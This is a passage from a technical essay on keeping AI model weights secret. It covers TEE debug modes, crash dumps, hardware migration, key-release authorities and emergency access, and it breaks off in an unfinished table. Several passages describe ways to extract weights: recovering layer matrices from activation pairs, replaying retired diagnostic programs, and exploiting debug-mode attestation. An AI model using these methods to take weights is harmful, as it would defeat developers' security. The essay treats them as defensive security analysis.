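Similar checks can find differences between chip types. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and requires equivalent results from all three. An engineer can run the same prompt on each type of chip and compare the model's output probabilities. Small differences are normal, because chips round their results and add numbers in different orders. If the differences are too large, the engineer can compare activations layer by layer to find where they diverge. These activations are selected tensors, and someone could use them to work out the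 weights if the system releases them in full.

Restrictions on engineers' access to users' conversations, not to weights, slowed this investigation. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its privacy policy "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The case therefore provides little evidence about the drawbacks of hiding weights, but it suggests that a developer planning to hide them should keep some way of seeing the inputs that caused a failure, such as asking users to share them. Anthropic's routine tests had also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

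Something similar happened in 2026, when three changes to the product around the model made the Claude Code programming tool work less well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that neither the company's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the faults at first. One bug took over a week to trace, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic credits users who sent in feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce. It later gave the faulty code changes and the surrounding code to its Opus 4.7 model for review, and the model found the bug, which the older Opus 4.6 had not. Reviewing code with AI is a useful substitute for debugging access because it doesn't require access to the weights.

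### When logs are not enough

OpenAI had a harder failure to debug in 2026, in Rockset, a database that ChatGPT uses to search users' documents and conversations. Bronson (2026) explains in *Core dump epidemiology* that the database's programs were crashing in ways that seemed impossible. The logs were little help because the fault often damaged the record of what the program had been doing. But OpenAI had kept full memory dumps of the crashes.

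Engineers studied a few crash dumps by hand, spending several days on a single crash, but made no progress. Then they had ChatGPT write a script that read the beginning of every dump from the previous year, extracted the contents of the processor's registers (its small internal storage locations) and sorted the crashes into three groups. The grouping showed that they had been confusing two separate problems.

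Some of the crashes came from one region and had a clear starting date. Engineers traced them to a single physical machine with a faulty processor. Several weeks of stress tests on it failed to reproduce the fault, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took the machine out of service.

The other crashes came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library. It caused a crash only if an interruption arrived within a window of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds while the program was handling an error. Interruptions came every 10⁻² seconds of processor time, so each error had roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a crash. An overloaded server could produce 10,000 errors a second, enough for a crash every few hours. A laboratory test with a million errors would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the bug.

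Rockset doesn't run a model, so these dumps contained no weights, but a dump from a model server could. Still, the script needed only the registers, and a similar script could run inside a TEE and output only the group each crash belonged to. OpenAI has since added the registers to its ordinary logs, so engineers can spot the hardware fault without a dump if it returns. But the engineers knew what to look for only after they had read several dumps by hand. Memory dumps are most useful for a fault that nobody has seen before, when nobody can write the right script in advance.

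### Crash dumps and the Storm-0558 case

Dumps are dangerous because engineers tend to move them somewhere convenient for debugging. The best-known warning is the theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group operating from China. The group used the key to forge login tokens and read customers' email, including email in business accounts that the key should not have opened.

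Microsoft first proposed a detailed explanation of how the hackers obtained the signing key in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023). In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a memory dump. The software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing bug left it there. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, and scans for leaked credentials missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

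In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it in a debugging environment. The company had not kept logs that could show the theft directly. It also said that its rules had not prohibited moving dumps out of production in 2021, although they do now.

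The case supports a rule against moving dumps, even if a dump was not the source of this leak. Dumps can also put model weights at risk, even when they leave out the chips' memory, because the server's main memory may hold the data key that decrypts the stored weights. That key is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to overlook in a dump of billions of bytes. If a developer needs dumps from model servers, it is safer to encrypt them for a TEE and analyse them there.

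### Debug modes of trusted execution environments

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, TEEs normally disable debugging features, including memory dumps on AI chips. But engineers need to develop software for TEEs, so manufacturers provide a debug mode that relaxes the protection.

| Technology | What becomes possible in debug mode | How attestation reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX (isolates one program) | A debugger outside can read and change the program's memory | A debug flag in the report |
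| Intel TDX (isolates a virtual machine) | The host can read and change the virtual machine's memory and processor state | A debug flag in the report |
| AMD SEV-SNP (isolates a virtual machine) | The host can ask the security processor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory | A debug flag in the launch policy, which the report includes |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves (isolate a virtual machine) | The parent server can read the messages that the enclave prints to its console | Software fingerprints consisting entirely of zeros |
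| NVIDIA GPUs (developer-tools mode) | Profiling and debugging tools work, because the GPU's protections are off | The GPU's debug status in the attestation results |

A Nitro console shows only what the program prints, whereas the Intel and AMD debug modes let the host read memory directly. In all five cases, someone chooses the mode at startup, so an engineer can't wait for a protected training run to fail and then switch it into debug mode. The engineer has to start again and hope that the fault returns. It may not, because debugging tools can change a fault's behaviour, as happened with Anthropic's compiler bug.

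The protection also depends on the key service, which must explicitly reject programs running in debug mode. With SGX, for example, a program can have the same fingerprint in debug and production mode. If the key service checks the fingerprint but ignores the debug flag, it will send the key to a program whose memory the host can read. Nitro is safer because its debug-mode fingerprint is all zeros, which won't match any approved program.

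Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if weights can be decrypted in a debug-mode TEE, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE too. A developer can avoid the problem by using debug mode only with weights that don't need protection, such as those of a published model. Engineers can then still use debug mode to develop software, but not to inspect the secret model when it fails.

### What the substitutes would miss

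Fixed telemetry, a set of metrics that the developer chooses in advance, is the simplest substitute for interactive debugging. It detects most jumps in loss, infinite values, slow machines and routing errors. It can miss a chip whose small errors shift the weights without changing the loss, and it misses any fault that doesn't affect the chosen metrics. Adding a metric requires changing the approved software.

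Automatic checks inside the TEE can examine far more, because they can read every tensor and release only a verdict. Altenbernd and colleagues tested one that looks for abnormal changes to the weights. It calculates *R*, the typical size of the changes in whichever group of weights is changing most, and raises an alarm when the difference in *R* between two steps satisfies

Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α*√Δ*G*).

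*μ* is the average difference during the early part of training, *α* is a sensitivity setting and Δ*G* is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step. With *α* set to 0.05, the threshold is 20 times the average difference when the gradient norm rises by 1, but only twice the average when it rises by 100. The threshold is lower for larger rises because a sudden change in the weights is more suspicious when the gradient has also jumped.

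When the checks flag a step, the program repeats it. In a model with 60 million weights, the artificial faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and repeating the suspect steps brought it back to 3.50. The checks took about 1 per cent of the running time. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a system that repeats the most vulnerable attention calculations and checks for abnormal values elsewhere, with an overhead of 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

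These results are encouraging, but the largest model in either study had about 1.3 billion weights, and Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. They switched the artificial fault off whenever the program repeated a step. A real chip might produce the same error twice, and the repetition would then seem to confirm the wrong answer. They also designed their check to ignore errors too small to cause an abnormal change in the weights, although such errors may add up.

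Replaying the steps on a second attested machine can catch a mistake that the first machine repeats. The second machine loads the same checkpoint, runs the same steps and compares its results with the first machine's. It can compare hashes of the weights, so no person needs to see the weights. This would catch even a tiny hardware error, as long as both machines do their calculations in exactly the same order. It would miss any fault that the two machines share, such as a compiler bug that gives the same wrong answer on both.

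Comparing hashes between replicas that are already training together takes less compute but is less effective. As Altenbernd and colleagues point out, the replicas combine their gradients before they update the weights. One corrupted gradient can therefore give every replica the same wrong update, and their hashes will still match.

A developer can also test a suspect machine without exposing the secret model's weights. The cloud company that worked with Ma and colleagues runs a small training job on each server and compares the results with known correct answers, but the test has to wait until the server is free. Some faulty servers in the study passed their tests at first and began to fail only after customers had trained models on them. A short test may also miss a fault that appears only at a certain temperature or load, as happened for several weeks with OpenAI's faulty processor.

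Engineers have the most freedom when they reproduce a failure on a smaller model, because they can use dumps, debug mode and interactive sessions without exposing anything important. This should find ordinary programming mistakes and many numerical errors. It would miss a compiler bug that appears only at certain sizes, like the one Anthropic had, and it would rarely reproduce a jump in loss that depends on the large model's exact weights.

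A full-sized model with random weights would be a better stand-in for the real model when engineers are investigating bugs that depend on size. It would run the same instructions on the same number of chips, and its weights would be worthless to a thief. However, the developer would have to take those chips away from other work during the test, and the test would still miss faults that depend on the real model's learned weights.

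To get past all four substitutes, a fault would have to appear only in the real model at full size, repeat identically on other machines and leave no sign in the existing metrics. None of the investigations described here clearly involved such a fault. But most of the engineers had ordinary access to their machines, so their experience doesn't prove they could have managed without it.

### Why a diagnostic program can be an access path

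To investigate such a fault, the developer would probably write a new diagnostic program and approve it to run inside the TEE. If the program can output any tensor an engineer requests, the engineer can request the weights. This requires no debug mode, and the attestation report will correctly show that the machine is running approved software.

Engineers who can see a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weights, even if the weight tensors themselves are blocked. Each layer multiplies its input activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get outputs *y* = *Wx*. If there were only one weight, a single pair of numbers would be enough to find it, since *w* = *y*/*x*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the width of the models that Ma and colleagues trained, 4,096 sufficiently different pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to solve for the entire matrix, apart from rounding errors. A single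 long document can supply that many, because every token produces a pair. Repeating this for each layer would recover most of the model.

Logs recorded during training can also leak the weights. If the program logs every change the optimiser makes to the weights, an engineer can add those changes to the starting values to get the final values.

Even summaries can be unsafe if the engineer chooses what they summarise. A program that reports the largest value in any chosen range will report a single weight when the range contains only one. Someone could then copy the model one number at a time, as they could with RAND's program that returns single weights. A safer diagnostic program would measure fixed quantities over large groups of numbers and strictly limit its total output.

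Someone other than the engineer requesting the data should review the program before it runs. If the key service requires an outside reviewer's consent, the company can't approve an extraction tool on its own, even under orders. Reviewing the source code won't help if the program that runs is different. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which let each party compile the source independently and check that the result is identical.

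The developer should also remove a diagnostic program from the approved list as soon as the investigation is over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone brings back a retired program with a known weakness and obtains the keys because the key service still accepts the program's fingerprint. An old diagnostic program would be just as useful to an employee ordered to extract the weights.

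## Why does moving weights to new hardware need an authority that can release the keys?

If only a developer's current machines can decrypt its weights, the developer will lose the weights when those machines wear out. Future machines, some running software that nobody has written yet, need a way to receive the keys. Whoever holds the enrolment authority decides which machines and programs can receive them.

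### How often the hardware changes

Developers use this authority often because they keep buying machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, publishes a series of short studies called *Data Insights*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), a study in the series, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A November study in the series estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62 per cent, of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old.

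Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster, at about fourfold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, three-quarters of that capacity would be less than a year old.

Most new machines are of a type the developer already uses, but new types also come out. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA has begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it has to keep up with new generations of all three. The machines may also belong to another company. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

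### Sealing a disk key to one computer

An office computer with an encrypted disk has the same problem on a small scale. Many such computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records which software has started.

As the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM records it in a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only add to the register, by the rule

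new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

The final value depends on every program that ran and on their order, so changing any of the programs changes the value.

To seal the disk key, the TPM encrypts it with a storage key that never leaves the chip and requires the register to hold a particular value before the disk key can be decrypted. The computer keeps the sealed key on its disk. When the computer next starts, the TPM checks the register and, if the value is right, decrypts the disk key and passes it to the operating system.

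If the TPM fails, its storage key is lost and no other chip can unseal the disk key. Moving the disk to another computer has the same result. A firmware update leaves the TPM intact but changes the value in the register, so the TPM won't release the key even though nothing is wrong. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview*, a guide to the disk encryption in Windows, lists all three events as causes of a locked drive, which can also result from docking a laptop.

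Microsoft advises administrators to suspend the protection before a planned update. When they resume it, the key is resealed to the computer's new state. The manual for systemd, a set of basic Linux system tools, similarly recommends removing the firmware condition before an update and creating a new one afterwards.

This works only while the old machine still runs. For unexpected failures, Microsoft provides a 48-digit recovery password and prefers that organisations store these passwords centrally. An organisation can also appoint a data recovery agent, whose certificate "acts as a master key" for every drive under the policy. Both are access paths, and the organisation has them because it would otherwise lose the data if a motherboard broke.

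### Why software updates are an access path

Resealing the key on every machine before every update would be impractical for a developer with thousands of servers. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (2022) describes a design for Linux computers that avoids this by sealing the disk key to a public key instead of an exact register value. The software's publisher calculates the register value each new version will produce and signs it. The TPM releases the disk key if the register holds a validly signed value.

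Updates then work without resealing, but whoever controls the publisher's signing key can decide which software reads the disk. The design also recommends a separate recovery key in case the TPM fails.

TEEs offer a similar choice. With Intel's SGX, the processor derives a sealing key partly from secrets stored in the chip at the factory, and Intel (2016) says it does not know one of them. A developer can tie the sealed data to its own signing key. Intel's *Video Series* explains that later versions of the program can then read the data, but only on the same computer. AMD (2020) describes a similar option for SEV-SNP, in which the sealing key depends on the chip, its firmware version and the signing key of the virtual machine's owner.

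A developer that seals model weights this way can sign an update that decrypts them and writes them to an ordinary disk. The chip will unseal the weights for that update as it would for a bug fix, because it checks the signature, not the program's purpose.

Signatures on retired versions also remain valid, so an attacker can restore a version with a known flaw, as Planas explains in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (2026). The Linux distribution openSUSE now prefers to store the current policy inside the TPM, protected by a recovery PIN, so that old versions stop working. This prevents the attack but lets anyone who knows the PIN control the policy.

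### One migration, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to move a model with a trillion weights from GPUs with 80 GB of memory to new ones with 200 GB. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 2 TB, so they need at least 25 of the old GPUs or 10 of the new ones. The encrypted weights are in storage, and an HSM holds the wrapping key.

| Step | What happens | Where weights or keys are readable | Who controls the step |
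|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol the new machines | Someone adds their chip type, firmware and software to the approved list | Nowhere new | The enrolment authority |
| Check attestation | Each machine sends a signed report, and a service compares it with the list | Nowhere new | Whoever runs the checking service, relying on the chip manufacturer's keys |
| Re-wrap the data key | The key service has the HSM unwrap the data key and encrypts it for the new machine | The data key, in the key service's protected hardware and the new TEE | Whoever sets the key service's policy |
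| Convert and re-divide the weights | A program decrypts the weights, changes their format if necessary and divides them among the new chips | All the weights, inside the new TEEs | Whoever approves the conversion program |
| Compare outputs | The old and new machines run the same test prompts | The weights, inside both sets of TEEs | Engineers, who need to see only the outputs |
| Retire the old machines | Someone removes them from the list, and the machines erase their keys and weights | Nowhere on the old machines, if the erasure works | The enrolment authority and data-centre staff |

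Re-wrapping is quick because it re-encrypts only a 32-byte key and leaves the 2 TB of stored weights unchanged. If the developer also wants a new data key, a machine has to decrypt and re-encrypt all the weights inside a TEE.

In NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, one service checks attestation reports and another releases keys. Different teams can run them, but the developer still depends on both. If the first service wrongly approves a machine, the second will send that machine the key.

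Conversion is riskiest if the program saves a converted copy of the model, because its normal job is then to write out all the weights. The program is meant to encrypt the copy with a key that only approved TEEs can obtain. Someone could make it use a key that an employee knows instead, and a reviewer might miss the change because it could be a single line of code. The developer can avoid saving a copy by converting the weights in memory each time it loads them, but this makes starts slower.

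The old machines have to stay available until the new ones pass their tests. The developer should then promptly remove the old machines from the list. If it doesn't, someone who later acquires one of them, or finds a flaw in its firmware, may be able to obtain the key with a valid attestation report.

### Moving to a different family of chips

This procedure assumes that the new chips can keep their memory private and prove what software they are running. In early 2026, few AI chips could do both. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey of public documentation by the blogger elsiejang1, found that only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have TEEs of their own.

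| Chip family | TEE on the AI chip in early 2026? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | Does not support large-scale training in protected mode |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Also encrypts traffic between GPUs and is beginning to support large-scale training |
| Google TPU | No | The seventh generation checks its software at startup but doesn't encrypt its memory |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Amazon isolates the server and can check its software before releasing the weights |
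| AMD Instinct | No | A TEE on the server's main processor can extend protection to the GPU over an encrypted link |

A developer moving weights from Blackwell GPUs to TPUs or Trainium would take them out of a chip-level TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which a TEE on the server's main processor controls the AI chip. elsiejang1 notes that this fallback is not fully secure and may leak information through side channels, such as the timing of memory transfers.

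The developer could instead keep its most sensitive weights on NVIDIA chips. That would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, which values matching each job to the most suitable chip and says it has committed to running its models on Trainium for the next decade. Google has an interest in adding confidential computing to its TPUs, since Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework named TPUs with this feature among the measures for its highest security level. But in October 2025 a Google representative confirmed that TPUs did not yet support it.

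### What an order to the enrolment authority could achieve

Even with suitable chips, nobody can write the full list of approved programs and chips in advance, because next year's don't have fingerprints yet. A rule that will admit them has to name a person, group or signing key that can approve them later. A government can order whoever holds that power to approve an unprotected server, or a program that copies the weights out of a TEE.

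TEEs do not protect against such an order. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the company's design does not protect against "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator", or against malicious software that the model's owner puts in the protected virtual machine. The design does protect the weights from the people who run the host computer, anyone who copies files off its disk and ordinary debugging tools.

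These exclusions make sense because the design, like other commercial TEEs, is meant to protect a model's owner from the company that hosts it. A no-access design would have to keep out the owner too.

NVIDIA gives the approved list and the key policy to a "key-release authority", which by default has no control over the host machines. If one developer employs both the team that runs the authority and the team that runs the hosts, this separation gives little protection against an order to that developer. A quorum of employees has the same weakness. An administrator who obeys a legal order has the same powers as one who is "compromised" in the usual sense of hacked or bribed. The logs will show a change made under such an order as properly authorised.

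A developer could reduce the authority's power over the keys by having the key service automatically admit any new server with the same type of chip, firmware and software as the old one. That would cover most purchases and repairs, but only while the manufacturer sells the chip and the software needs no changes.

Automatic checks help less with new software. A key service can verify who signed a program, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will leak a secret. Experts can sometimes prove that a small program won't, but this would be much harder for training software, which is large, reads and rewrites all the weights, and changes often.

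### How existing migration tools choose a destination

Cloud companies already move protected virtual machines between servers to repair or update the hardware. Their tools keep the data secret from the administrators who carry out the move, but someone still has to decide which destinations are acceptable.

In Intel's TDX, a small protected program called a migration TD (for "trust domain", Intel's name for a protected virtual machine) makes that decision. Intel (2025) describes the process in its migration specification:

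1. The source server links a migration TD to the virtual machine before it finishes recording the virtual machine's initial state. The migration TD's fingerprint then appears in the virtual machine's attestation report.
2. Another migration TD runs on the destination server. The two typically check each other's attestation reports, and they apply a policy on matters such as the minimum firmware version.
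3. If the destination is acceptable, they exchange temporary keys over a secure connection.
4. Intel's protected software on the source server encrypts the virtual machine's memory and processor state with these keys. The ordinary host software carries the encrypted data across but can't read it.
5. The destination server decrypts the data inside its own TEE and protects it with a new memory key.

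Any company may write a migration TD. A key service could therefore require one that an outsider has reviewed, and check its fingerprint before releasing the weights. But someone still has to choose that migration TD and decide when to replace it. Migration also moves only the virtual machine's own memory and processor state, so the developer would have to transfer weights in a GPU's memory separately.

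Migration adds code that can contain security flaws. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) at Google worked with Intel to examine the TDX version that introduced live migration and another large feature. Together with related changes, these features added 34,862 lines of code. The team found one flaw that let the host completely take over a protected virtual machine and four that could leak the confidential memory of Intel's own protected software. Intel has fixed all five. The team did not review the migration TD itself because it was not considered ready.

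AMD's SEV-SNP uses a similar program called a migration agent, which also appears in the attestation report. AMD lets the agent apply whatever policy its author chooses. The agent can also store a paused virtual machine long-term and restore it later, on the same server or another one. Intel's specification does not support this, because it requires both servers to be running during the move. A stored copy could help a developer recover from the loss of a data centre, but if the agent's policy allowed it, an employee under orders could also restore the copy on a machine of the government's choice.

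*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposes small changes to AMD's design that would let third parties detect when a virtual machine has moved to a vulnerable server.

HSMs transfer only keys, which is enough if the encrypted weights are already at the new site. Before sending a key, the old HSM typically checks a certificate that the manufacturer installed in the new one. The customer's administrators choose the destination, and often a quorum of them must approve it. If the developer marks the key as non-exportable when creating it, the administrators can't transfer it, and the key lasts only as long as the device.

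### Fixed rules, public logs and waiting periods

A developer could limit the enrolment authority by building restrictions into the HSM that releases the keys.

The strictest restriction is a list of approved chips and programs that nobody can change. This would block an order to add an extraction program, but it would also block security fixes. If a developer had locked its list before Google's team examined TDX, its key service would have kept accepting only the flawed version. The developer would also lose the model once it could no longer obtain working chips of an approved type.

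With a public log, the HSM releases keys only to programs whose fingerprints the developer has published. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so outsiders who keep copies can tell if someone deletes or alters an entry. The developer could still obey an order, but doing so would leave a public trace. That trace might reveal little, because a fingerprint doesn't show what a program does. To find out, outsiders would need the source code and a reproducible build, but developers usually keep their training code secret. Independent inspectors could instead review that code under a confidentiality agreement.

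If a new entry took effect only after 14 days, inspectors would have time to examine the program and the developer could challenge the order in court. The wait alone wouldn't stop the program from receiving the keys once it ended, so someone outside the developer's control would also need the power to block the program.

A fourteen-day delay is tolerable for a hardware migration that the developer has planned for months. It would be far too long for a training run like ByteDance's, in which engineers changed code or data 31 times in a month. It would also leave a known security flaw open for two weeks. An exception for urgent fixes would solve that problem, but an employee under orders could label an extraction program an urgent fix.

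All three restrictions depend on the HSM's software. If the developer's administrators can update that software or reset the clock that measures the 14 days, they can remove the restriction and then approve the extraction program.

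## How does emergency access work, and what happens when nobody has it?

A rule that lets engineers skip a 14-day wait for urgent fixes is a form of break-glass access. The name comes from fire alarms with a glass cover that people break only in an emergency. Companies keep such exceptions because the system that controls access can itself fail. For example, a faulty update might make an AI developer's key-management service reject every request. Training would stop as soon as a machine needed a key, and the update might also lock out the engineers who could undo it.

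Google Cloud lists last-resort access first among the steps it recommends to customers who want to keep working through an outage. Some of the most detailed public guidance on such access is in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a handbook by Google engineers. Its chapter *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) covers break-glass access to ordinary online services, but most of the procedure would also suit a system that protects model weights.

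### From request to review

Barrett and colleagues would generally limit break-glass access to site reliability engineers, the staff who keep a service running. To get emergency access to the network, these engineers must also be in a "panic room", a location with extra physical security. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which on-call engineers moved to panic rooms with backup access to the company's live systems.

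The engineer gives a reason for the request, preferably a ticket or bug report number, because software can check a number more easily than free text. If the ticket concerns the key service, for instance, the software can deny access to stored checkpoints. But the software can't verify that the emergency is real, and a dishonest engineer can open a ticket.

Someone else then approves the request. This catches mistakes and forces an attacker to corrupt or deceive at least two people. It works only if the approver feels able to refuse, which Barrett and colleagues point out is hard when the request comes from a manager or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. For very risky operations, they also have the requesting engineer confirm on a locked-down phone, because an attacker who takes over one office computer could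 take over several and fake every approval.

Oracle describes a stricter arrangement for its cloud service, in which three people must act together to use an emergency key. One has the password to the file that stores the key, another has the password that decrypts it, and the third manages the computer they use.

Emergency access should also expire, but the time limit is hard to set. Google explains that staff need to have emergency credentials in advance, since the company's usual login service may be what has failed. Credentials that last only a day would expire before staff could finish repairing a two-day outage, but a thief could use credentials that last for months until they expire. A developer could reduce this problem by issuing long-lived credentials that open only short sessions, with a new approval for each session.

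Every use of emergency access should set off an alarm. In one of its annual disaster drills, Google had engineers try emergency credentials while the normal access controls were down. The security team confirmed that the right alert had fired and that the request was legitimate.

Logs are useful only if they record what the engineer did, such as "installed configuration file X". An entry like "opened an interactive session" gives almost no detail. Barrett and colleagues add that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many tools that record such sessions.

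At Google, the engineer's own team typically reviews emergency ("break-glass") access, for example by going through the past week's cases at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a system they don't need. They can also see which tasks often require emergency access and build safer everyday tools for those tasks. A central team looks for signs of outside intruders, since those signs might seem harmless to any one team.

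Finally, the company replaces the credentials. Oracle's three keyholders create a new emergency key after each use. For companies recovering from an attack, Google says that if the key to stored data was on a compromised machine, the safest course is to change the key and re-encrypt the data. An AI developer would have to do the same if an emergency session might have exposed a data key. It would also have to destroy the copies encrypted under the old key, but it couldn't recall weights that someone had already copied.

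### Google's locked safe

In September 2012, Google staff lost access to an internal password manager that stored the WiFi password for the company's commuter buses, among other passwords. The transport team had emailed thousands of employees to say the WiFi password had changed, and so many of them looked it up that the password manager stopped responding. Traffic then moved to the backup copy, which failed in the same way.

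According to Adkins and colleagues, the password manager had run for five years without an outage, and the engineer on call had never had to repair it. Restarting it required a smart card for a hardware security module (HSM). Google kept these cards in safes at several offices, but employees in Australia couldn't open their safe because its combination was stored in the password manager, which was down.

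A colleague in California had memorised the combination to the safe there and fetched a card, but the service still wouldn't start. The Australian team then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and their cards produced the same error. The engineers took another hour to realise that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

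Google had enough spare cards, but it lacked practice, and it had stored the combination to a safe only in the service that the safe's contents were meant to restart. One rehearsal would probably have revealed both problems. Google now advises companies to set a minimum frequency for emergency exercises, because people under stress may be unable to use unfamiliar tools.

The engineers needed only to restart the password manager, not to read the passwords in it. An AI developer could likewise give its staff smart cards that can restart the key service but can't export a key. This would be safe only if the HSM also checked which software it was helping to start. Otherwise, someone with a card could start a modified version of the service that released the keys to anyone.

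### Meta's outage in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, now called Meta, disconnected itself from the internet. A statement quoted in Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) attributed the outage to configuration changes on the routers that carry traffic between the company's data centres. Communications of the ACM traces the failure to a bug in an auditing tool. The company's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, could no longer reach its data centres. They automatically withdrew the routes that let the rest of the internet find them, so users couldn't reach them even though they were still running.

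The outage lasted more than seven hours, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes. Employees lost their email and internal tools, and some couldn't enter their offices because their digital badges stopped working. BTW Media, summarising Meta's account, reports that security measures made the data centres hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access.

The security measures slowed the repair but did not cause the failure, and it is unclear how many of the seven hours they added. As with Google's safe, part of the problem was that the tools for repairing the system depended on the system itself. Google tries to avoid this by putting essential services on self-contained racks in different places, so that engineers who can reach one rack can restore the other systems from there.

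Meta's engineers needed to get into buildings and change router settings. Similar emergency access at an AI developer would not expose the weights, as long as the machines encrypt the weights before sending them over the network and people inside the data centre can't defeat the trusted execution environments (TEEs) by physical attack.

### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society for researchers who study encryption, permanently locked itself out of the result of its 2025 election. It held the election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could work out the outcome or read someone's vote without the third.

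Members voted from 17 October to 16 November, according to Briefly's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*. After voting closed, one trustee turned out to have lost their private key. The society's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the result was technically impossible to obtain.

The IACR voided the election and arranged another. Heise's *WTF* reports that the trustee resigned and that the IACR changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough. DIGIT adds that the IACR also introduced written procedures for the trustees and appointed a replacement trustee for the rerun.

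Of the three cases, this is the closest to losing the wrapping key for a model's checkpoints. The encrypted data was intact and its owners all wanted it back, but no repair could make it readable. A society can ask its members to vote again, whereas an AI developer would have to pay for months of computing to repeat a training run.

### How many holders should have to agree?

The IACR's change of rule made an enormous difference to the risk of losing the key. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance of losing their share, and the losses are independent. A 3-of-3 rule works only if all three shares survive, so it fails with probability

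1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

That is nearly three times the risk with a single holder. A 2-of-3 rule fails only if at least two holders lose their shares:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

The change therefore makes a lock-out about 50 times less likely. However, two people can now use the key without the third, so an attacker or a government has fewer people to persuade. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request, again independently.

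| Rule | Chance that too few shares survive | Chance that enough holders agree to an improper request |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |

Having five holders instead of three lets the developer reduce the risks of both loss and misuse, rather than choose between them. A 4-of-5 rule is safer than 3-of-3 on both counts, and 3-of-5 is safer than 2-of-3. However, the developer has to find more trustworthy people and bring more of them together in an emergency.

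The calculation also depends on how long the shares go unchecked. If each holder has a 2 per cent risk of losing their share each year and nobody checks for five years, each has a 9.6 per cent chance of having lost it. A 2-of-3 rule then fails about 2.6 per cent of the time. If the company checks every year and replaces any missing share while the other two survive, the risk of failure over the five years falls to about 0.6 per cent.

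Real losses and decisions are often not independent. Google had cards in several offices, but the engineers made the same mistake with each one, so they all failed and more cards would not have helped. Similarly, the figures for improper requests would mean little if the company told every holder to cooperate.

### Keeping emergency access to emergencies

Staff may start using an emergency procedure for ordinary work. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a strong culture of auditing, break-glass access can become routine and the reviews can become a formality. Google also warns against giving senior employees special accounts that can't be revoked in the normal way, because those accounts would be very attractive to attackers.

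An insider might create the emergency. O'Reilly's *Design Tradeoffs*, another chapter of the Google handbook, gives the example of an online shop that sends customers' card details straight to a payment company. If the connection fails, the shop stores the details until the connection is restored. A dishonest employee could cut the connection and then steal the stored details. Similarly, an employee who wanted a model's weights could break the key service and volunteer to repair it.

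Misuse of emergency access would be harder to undo for model weights than for most systems. A reviewer can reverse an unjustified settings change a week later, but cannot take back weights that an engineer has copied. Apple avoided this risk by building Private Cloud Compute without an emergency bypass for its staff.

A developer that wants to keep emergency access can reduce the risk by approving narrow actions in advance. Barrett and colleagues recommend small tools that each do one thing, because the approver then knows exactly what the engineer will do. Many emergencies at an AI developer would need only a tool like this, and those that need broader powers can usually wait.

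| Emergency | Action that would solve it | Could it wait a day? | Remaining risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
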